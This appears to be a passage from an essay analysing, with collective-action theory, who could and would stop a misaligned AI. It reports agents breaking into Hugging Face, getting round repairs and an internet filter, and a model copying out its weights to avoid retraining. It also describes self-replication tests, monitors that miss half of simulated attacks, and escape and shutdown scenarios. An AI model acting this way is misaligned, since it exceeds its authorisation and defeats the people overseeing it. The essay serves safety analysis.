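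OpenAI learned partly by accident that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

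Hugging Face acted alone, but only to protect itself. It could not switch off the agents, which were running on OpenAI's side. From 13 to 19 July they kept attacking OpenAI's internal network, and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Stopping them for good was up to OpenAI. For that task, r was probably 1. OpenAI had the means and a strong reason to act, but for weeks it did not understand what was happening.

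Part of the trouble was that knowledge was unevenly spread within OpenAI. One team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the Artifactory outage in July did not know how significant this was. They approved repairs and let the tests resume, and the agents found a way round the repairs by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Stopping the tests at the start of July would have been cruder than repairing Artifactory, but it would probably have prevented the break-in.

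These agents were a harder test than Fable because they exploited flaws, shared what they learned and recovered from a partial clean-up. Even so, they do not seem to have been trying to survive. Perez reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the incident, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of how OpenAI stopped its agents from 19 July onwards is its own.

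### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Two cases from one summer could easily be unusual, so Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. He started with 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. He found that nothing had stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%. He did not count a system as stopped if the only response was an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete.

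In the other 241 incidents, the stop usually came from an institution.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A cloud provider or platform | 34 |
| A cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972, and he judged none of them impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

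The pattern is different for agentic systems, which are closer to the AI in question because they pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The following breakdown comes from Perez's counts and percentages.

| Outcome | Systems that only produce an output | Systems that assist a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
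| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Agentic systems were the most likely to be stopped, at 32% compared with 18% for systems that only produce an output. When a stop was unavailable, what was missing was nearly always technical. But the most common outcome was that somebody could have stopped the system and did not. This happened in 47 of the 85 agentic incidents where a stop was available, which counts against the assumption that it is enough for a few people to be able to stop a system.

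The numbers are less reliable than they look. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident separately, and then settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, those results are 0.46 and 0.32. The models also often disagreed about how autonomous a system was, which is the basis for the table's columns. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

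His finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal failures because no law required anyone to remove them, although platforms also lack a reliable way to screen such material in advance. A reader who gives the screening problem more weight would classify many of those cases as technical failures.

The database is also a poor sample. If an engineer quietly shuts down a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the incident is less likely to appear, so the true rate of stopping may be higher. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, where there may be only seconds to react. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning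 to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. The database is useful evidence about whether people use the powers they have, but it contains almost no evidence about a misaligned AI that resists being stopped.

### Making a pause the default

One response to hesitant or uninformed holders is to rely less on their judgement. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

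Under this rule, OpenAI's staff can't let the agents continue if they are unsure whether the agents are safe, whereas in May and June they would have needed to conclude that the agents were dangerous before stopping them. The rule also makes the pause somebody's job, so colleagues are less likely to wait for each other. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough to matter in July, since according to Willison the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several clusters.

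A rule of pausing first would cause more false alarms. It would have stopped Fable too, and Anthropic still maintains there was little to worry about. Pausing an internal test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, so a company could reasonably use a stricter rule for tests.

Stopping the system then depends on the monitor. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it has also described using lessons from the incident to make a monitor better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour, so success on this case is weak evidence of success on the next one.

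Anthropic has published less favorable figures about its own monitoring, which Axios also reports. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, the monitor caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If an automatic shutdown had depended on this monitor, it would never have started for those 20 attacks, half of the total. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

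## Stopping a system that has copied itself elsewhere

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own servers. If a misaligned AI copies itself to machines outside its developer's control, switching off the original leaves the copies running. Stopping it then becomes less of a best-shot good, where one actor's effort is enough, and more of a weakest-link good, where one failure can undo everyone else's work.

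How far copying turns resistance into a large-group problem depends on how fast the copies spread and how fast people remove them. Suppose there are a million copies, and their number doubles every three days if nobody interferes (about 26% growth a day). The owners of the machines would have to remove just over a fifth of the copies each day to stop the total from rising. If they removed half each day, about one copy would be left after a month. But if 1% of the owners never did anything, 10,000 copies would survive and could spread again to any machine that still had the flaw that let them in. Nearly all the owners would therefore have to act to get rid of the AI, though only some are needed to slow it.

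Owners of ordinary computers therefore begin to look like a latent group, because cleaning one machine among a million makes no noticeable difference. An owner may not know that a copy is there, and the authorities may not know either. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on could be effectively impossible. They consider a shutdown fairly straightforward if the copies have reached only data centres, but are unsure whether it is technically feasible once the copies have spread widely across personal computers.

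### Two computer worms

Nobody has yet had to clear a self-copying AI from the world's computers, but defenders have long experience with worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The worms WannaCry and Conficker both spread through flaws in Microsoft Windows, but containing them took very different numbers of people.

The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on a computer and demanded a ransom, and within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it that same day for about $10, expecting only to study the traffic. Any copy that got an answer from the address shut itself down, so one person had halted the spread. Registering the address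 did not unlock files or remove the worm from infected computers, and more than a year later copies on a very large number of machines were still contacting it.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Its copies checked a daily list of web addresses for new instructions. At first the list had 250 addresses, few enough for defenders to register in advance. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a working group with security companies, academic researchers, several registries (which manage web addresses with endings such as .org or .cn) and ICANN, which coordinates the registries. The worm's makers responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group then had to persuade registries around the world to block these addresses, since one unblocked address might be enough to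 get an instruction through.

The working group largely cut the makers off from their worm, but it could not make owners clean their computers. Estimates of how many computers were infected in early 2009 range from about 9 million to 15 million. Microsoft was still finding Conficker on about 1.7 million computers in mid-2011 and on roughly 400,000 in 2015.

Olson's theory fits this record well. The registries and companies were few enough to notice who was helping, and they cooperated. The owners were a latent group, and hundreds of thousands of them had still done nothing after six years. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, as it also did two months before WannaCry.

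A misaligned AI could be harder to contain than either worm. Hutchins succeeded because WannaCry's makers had given it a kill switch, and an AI trying to survive would have no reason to give itself one. Conficker's makers had to write a new version after defenders blocked the old one, whereas a capable AI might adapt by itself.

### What AI systems can do so far

Self-replication evaluations test whether an AI can set up a working copy of a model on another machine. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes rapid progress on the separate skills involved. On 11 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse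 at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole process at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed each model to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Some models refused, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count as failures.

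| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, copied itself. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures its skill at installing a model. To copy itself, Opus would also have to steal its weights from Anthropic.

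In another run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving within a region, but Palisade expects borders to make it legally very difficult to shut the copies down. Removing every copy might require four governments to act instead of one.

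The targets were easy, since each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack, though it had to find the flaw itself. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The intrusion at Hugging Face two months later weakens this objection, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company and spread through its systems. But those agents kept running on OpenAI's side, so the incident doesn't show whether agents can set up independent copies of themselves.

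A model that can replicate may not be inclined to. Palisade's models were following instructions, and Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a 2025 study which argued that a system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

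Two broad reviews are more cautious than Palisade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems could not combine the skills needed for a loss of control over long periods in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found only two suitable studies of autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, and rated the evidence "speculative". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, when Opus 4 was new and the success rate in Palisade's test would have been 6%.

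The results indicate that several models can copy themselves onto poorly defended machines when someone tells them to, and that they have quickly become better at it. Nobody has shown a model doing this across the real internet without being told to. Palisade's tests predate Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they may understate what the best models can now do.

### Scarce hardware and open weights

A common reply is that the most capable models need specialised chips, which few machines have. If such a model escaped, it could not run on a laptop. It would have to stay in data centres, whose owners are much easier to find than the owners of a million home computers. The number of holders, m, would then stay small, even if all of them had to act.

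Air and colleagues accept part of this. The larger Qwen model they used takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips, which few internet-connected servers have. They think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips. An AI could try to rent machines instead, but a cloud company can close the account. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and online financial services check identities strictly to make renting harder.

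The reply is much weaker for small open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues calculate that it would fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Yet when neither model refused, it did as well in their test as GPT-5.4.

In research announced on 12 October 2026, Anthropic tested even cheaper hardware, mainly internet-connected devices such as televisions and ovens, which often have poor security. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could manage many of the steps in replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion, and stronger models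 completed the sequence, but only in simplified tests with some of the security removed.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's estimate that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices, and it expected the spread to be slow, with copies taking days to double. Defenders can use that time only if they know about the spread, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Copies that double every three days would multiply tenfold in those ten days.

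More capable AIs can run on fewer machines, so the most dangerous models would have the fewest places to copy themselves. A model small enough to run on a television is, for now, much less capable, but small models are improving, so this trade-off may not last. A frontier model might also get round it by leaving smaller models behind to work towards its goals. Opus 4.6 did something similar when it installed Qwen on instruction, though a misaligned AI would have to rely on a different model to carry on its work.

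A model can also spread to many machines without any hacking if its developer publishes the weights. The developer cannot recall the copies people download. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals and disable other safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. If such a model turned out to be misaligned, m would be large from the first day. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled every running copy, but nobody could do the same with Qwen.

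### Three options the United States might use alone

If copies had already spread around the world, a government might look for a single action that would stop them all. This would bring r, the number of holders who must act, back down to 1. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three candidates. Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might in theory carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI so dangerous that people would accept severe damage to stop it.

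One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows would reduce it to a tenth of its strength. Vermeer argues that nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off. The pulses might also hurt people more than the AI, by destroying the electricity and communications people need to fight it.

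The US government could launch the weapons without anyone's help. But to other nuclear powers this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, so the plan also depends on each of them deciding not to strike back. We would miss this weakest link if we counted only the people who launch the weapons.

The United States could instead try to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

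- **Routing.** The large companies that form the internet's backbone could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of these companies would have to do it at once, and most are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might still find routes through smaller networks.
- **Web addresses.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers keep local records that would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
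- **Physical connections.** Workers could disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, so a full disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

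Vermeer thinks the root servers might be the most manageable target, but all twelve operators would have to take part. If each were independently 90% likely to agree, the chance that all twelve would agree would be 28%. It would rise to 73% if the US government could compel the nine on its territory and had to persuade only the other three.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose connections they depend on.

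The last option is to release specialised AI tools. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. One government or company could perhaps release such a tool alone. If it worked, it would clean the machines that millions of owners had neglected to clean, so stopping the AI would no longer depend on the latent group.

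Vermeer considers tools such as a hunter/killer AI more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could break into. But it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and people could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to win.

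| Option | Who would have to cooperate | What it could do to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | The US government, with other nuclear powers holding back | Damage its hardware, to an unknown extent |
| Stopping internet routing | Nearly all the backbone companies | Contain it |
| Disabling the root servers | All 12 operators | Hinder or contain it |
| Disconnecting cables and exchanges | Thousands of workers at hundreds of sites | Slow it down |
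| Specialised AI tools | Whoever builds and releases them | Starve or delete it, if they work |

None of these is a reliable way to get r back to 1. The two that need the fewest people to start are a nuclear operation, which could cause a war, and a technology that does not yet exist. The claim that a few holders make mass free riding irrelevant is therefore much weaker after an AI has spread.

Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. With plans already in place, many countries could act quickly on their own territory, which would do less damage than one global action. Governments that planned together would resemble the Conficker working group more than the owners of infected computers, because each would notice if another failed to do its part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four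 runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

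## Whether those able to stop an AI would pay the cost

A company or government that can stop a misaligned AI may still decide that it has too much to lose by doing so. Humanity is a privileged group only if a successful shutdown is worth more to such a holder (V) than the holder would lose by acting (C). In an emergency, a holder could probably estimate C fairly well, since lost customers and idle servers are easy to count. V would be harder to judge because the AI might turn out to be harmless.

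### Acting under doubt

A holder who is unsure has to discount V for the chance that the AI is harmless, and again for the chance that the shutdown fails. If d is the probability that the AI is dangerous and s is the probability that stopping it works, a self-interested holder acts when

d × s × V > C.

Dividing both sides by s × V gives the probability of danger above which acting is worthwhile:

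d > C / (s × V).

If a holder's V is 100, C is 10, and a shutdown has a 0.8 chance of working, the threshold is 10/80, or 0.125, so the holder should act if the probability of danger seems higher than one in eight. If C were 40, the holder would have to think danger more likely than not. If C were 90, it would still be less than V, but the holder would not act even if certain of the danger, because a shutdown that might fail would be worth only 80.

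The formula treats C as a cost that the holder pays whether or not the alarm is real. Some costs arise only after a false alarm. An official who shuts down a harmless system may lose her job, and a company may face lawsuits from its customers. If B is this extra cost, the holder expects to pay (1 − d) × B of it, and acts when

d × s × V > C + (1 − d) × B.

Collecting the terms in d gives

d > (C + B) / (s × V + B).

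If B is 20, the threshold in the example rises from 0.125 to 0.3, so fear of a false alarm can stop a holder from acting on suspicions that would otherwise be strong enough.

A holder can also wait for better evidence. If d is 0.2 and we ignore B, acting now is worth 0.2 × 80 − 10, or 6. If a week's investigation would settle whether the AI is dangerous, the holder would incur C only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.2 × (80 − 10), or 14, provided the shutdown stayed as likely to work. But if the AI spends the week copying itself and s falls below 0.4, it is better to act at once. This comparison leaves out any harm the AI does in the meantime.

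### What makes stopping expensive

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments extend years into the future. A company that owes this much needs its customers to keep paying, so a long shutdown could threaten its survival.

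When a company pauses, its rivals may gain what it loses. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a developer that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Competition can therefore lower s, the chance that pausing prevents the harm, as well as raise C, the cost of pausing. If four other companies are building equally dangerous systems, one company's pause might have only a 0.05 chance of preventing the harm. In the example, the pause would then be worth at most 5 and cost 10, so the company would not pause even if it were certain of the danger.

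This argument is much weaker when a company's own system is already misbehaving. Switching it off removes the danger from that system whatever rivals do, so s stays high, although rivals may still take the company's customers.

C also grows as people rely more on a system. A developer that stops a model before release loses mainly time and future sales. Once hospitals and banks have built the model into their work, switching it off hurts them too. Their losses add to the holder's C only if the holder then faces lawsuits, lost contracts or lost votes. When the US government restricted Fable in June 2026, the losses fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers, so the government lost little by giving the order.

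Blame for a false alarm is easier to reduce than lost revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also propose that reviewers judge a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence at the time, not by its outcome. In the example, removing all blame for an honest false alarm would bring the threshold back down from 0.3 to 0.125.

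Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to answer for every important decision to go ahead. By their definition, a person has control over an AI only if they have something to lose by failing to stop it. A penalty for ignoring a real danger would give that person more reason to act, as would reducing what they lose by acting. However, a manager who faces a penalty for inaction and none for false alarms may stop too many harmless systems. The researchers rely on published records of challenged decisions to keep such choices honest, and they warn that the number of stops alone is a poor measure of control.

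### When each holder waits for another

Even a holder whose threshold has been passed may do nothing if someone else could act instead. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave this problem its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his game, one volunteer is enough to provide a good for everybody, but only those who volunteer bear the burden of providing it. If nobody volunteers, everybody goes without the good.

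A player in this game does best to free ride if she expects someone else to volunteer, and to volunteer if she expects nobody else to. Diekmann compared the result to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had found among witnesses to emergencies, each of whom may leave it to the others to help. Diekmann (1993) later counted Olson's privileged groups as examples of the game when two or more members would each gain enough to act alone.

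If there are m holders, there are m stable outcomes in which one of them acts and the rest wait. To reach one of these outcomes, the holders usually need to coordinate on who will act. If they are identical and cannot coordinate, the remaining stable outcome is for each to act with the same probability, which game theorists call the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

That probability follows from a comparison of two payoffs. A holder who acts gets V − C for certain. A holder who waits gets V unless all the others wait too. If w is the probability that any one holder waits, the chance that the other m − 1 all wait is w^(m−1), so waiting is worth V × (1 − w^(m−1)). A holder is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two payoffs are equal, which requires

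w^(m−1) = C / V.

The chance that nobody acts is w^m, or (C/V)^(m/(m−1)). With C at a quarter of V, the results are as follows.

| Holders who could act alone (m) | Chance that a given holder acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

A single holder always acts, because nobody else can. Each extra holder makes it more likely that nobody acts, because each holder becomes less willing as the number of possible substitutes grows. In a very large group, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25%, the ratio of C to V. If each holder instead had a fixed 50% chance of acting, a group of ten would almost never fail.

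Doubt makes the problem worse, because it reduces what a volunteer can expect to achieve. If V is 100, s is 0.8 and d is 0.2, a shutdown attempt is worth 16 to each holder. With C at 10, the ratio of C to this value is 10/16, or 0.625. Two holders would both wait 39% of the time, and five would all wait 56% of the time, even though any one of them would act if she were the only person able to.

These percentages are not forecasts. Experiments have generally not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It*, a paper on Diekmann's game, acknowledges that large groups have often overcome free riding. The model also assumes that everyone decides at the same moment. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) analyses what happens when players can see what the others do. Each player then decides how long to wait for someone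 else to volunteer, and the delay harms everyone. Companies watching each other's response to a dangerous system might therefore stop it too late.

In practice, those able to stop an AI also differ from each other, which makes it easier to settle who should act. A model's developer usually understands it best and can stop it with the least disruption, so a cloud company or a government may reasonably expect the developer to act. But if the developer hasn't noticed the problem and the others assume it has, no one acts. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by deciding in advance who must act: its staff must pause a suspicious agent unless they can clear it within 30 minutes.

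### Favoured players in the laboratory

Reuben and Riedl's experiment shows how people behave when acting is clearly in their own interest, because the favoured player in each privileged group maximised her own earnings by contributing all 20 of her tokens. Average contributions per round were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured player (out of 20) | 17.0 | 18.4 |
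| Each of the other two players in her group (out of 20) | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Each player in an ordinary group (out of 20) | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Privileged group, total (out of 60) | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary group, total (out of 60) | 12.6 | 47.2 |

The favoured players gave most of what they had, as Olson would expect. Their decision to keep back three tokens in every 20 is harder to explain, because it reduced their own earnings as well as the group's. When nobody could punish, the favoured players gave less after rounds in which the other two had given little. In the last round, when holding back could no longer influence anyone, privileged groups gave about as much as they would if the favoured player gave everything and the others nothing. Reuben and Riedl conclude that the favoured players had withheld tokens to discipline the others. This pattern disappeared when players could fine each other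 directly.

A company or government with a great deal at stake might also put off a shutdown to make others contribute, even if it could bear the losses itself. Three tokens are a small loss in a game where every token counts equally, but delaying a shutdown would do much more harm if the AI could copy itself while the holders argued.

Favoured players also got little thanks for their generosity. In ordinary groups, players were more lenient towards someone who had given more than the third member. In privileged groups they were not, and they tended to fine the favoured player simply for being favoured, especially in the early rounds. (Ordinary groups gave more in total when punishment was possible, although that difference was not statistically significant.)

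The other players may have seen the favoured player's contribution as selfish. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, found that team members were more inclined to cooperate when the member with the strongest incentive made a sacrifice by contributing than when she gained by it. Weisser (2011), in *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups*, found that players who could not communicate might contribute less the more the other members stood to gain.

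If companies behave the same way, a developer that pauses only to protect itself will not inspire its rivals to follow. A pause that visibly hurts the developer might do more to inspire them, but a self-interested developer has less reason to make one. In the experiments, however, everyone knew exactly what the favoured player would earn from each token, whereas AI companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are.

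### Pauses that companies made alone

Developers stopped some of their own work several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it halted some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in the training that prepares the company's latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

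OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

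Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In OpenAI's tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic had similar reasons to stop some of its work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted its external tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

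These decisions count against the view that competition prevents one company from stopping alone. The companies had just seen their own systems misbehave, so d was high, and stopping the work would deal with at least the immediate danger. They also had more to lose from a repeat, which could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. These reasons made a pause worthwhile even without help from rivals.

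But C was also lower than it could have been. The pauses mainly affected training, testing and an unreleased model, and those that have ended lasted only weeks. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable, which its customers were already using, until the government ordered it to restrict access. These cases support the claim that a company will interrupt its own work when its systems misbehave, but they give little reason to expect a company to switch off its main product over a one-in-eight chance that it is misaligned.

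Also, no independent source has documented everything the companies paused, or what they would have done anyway. A developer may delay a model because it is unreliable or expensive to run, but attribute the delay to safety because that makes the company look better.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

Companies have been much less willing to slow down alone when the danger comes from the whole industry. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing powerful models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

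Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that the industry was improving its most capable models too quickly. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies permanently host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

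A company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and it still decides whether to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that these evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

A company can still reasonably make its pause conditional on others pausing too. Suppose that d is 0.2, and that pausing alone would cost a company 10 and have a 0.05 chance of preventing harm worth 100 to it. The expected benefit is only 1, so the company carries on. If all five leading companies paused together, none would pull ahead, so the cost to each might fall to 4, and the chance of success might rise to 0.8. The expected benefit to each would then be 16. Such a company could sincerely want all five to pause and still refuse to go first.

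But an insincere company could make the same offer, because a company that says "we will if they will" doesn't have to act while another holds out, and another probably will. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model. His position is closer to what the other companies have done than to what they have said, since they too have stopped work on their own systems without an agreement.

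Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company start by publishing the names of the people who can stop a system, along with evidence that they have stopped it or tested the procedure. A company can do this alone and with little sacrifice. Because it would not slow any company down, it would not solve the problem of competition from rivals, but it would let outsiders check whether a company that offers to pause has anyone with the authority to do so.

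### States that sabotage each other's projects

Governments could solve the companies' problem by forcing all of them to slow down, but governments have rivals too. Amodei concedes in his essay that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. President Trump has shown little interest in slowing down. In September he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside audits.

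In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivalry could itself restrain governments. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they expect that a rival would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack. Knowing this, each state would hold back from building such an AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

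The idea helps with collective action. A government may want a rival's project stopped for the sake of its own security, even if it doesn't care about humanity or believe that the AI is misaligned. That security is part of its V and may be worth a great deal to it. If any one of several states can disable a dangerous project, restraint no longer requires the builder's consent, and r falls to 1.

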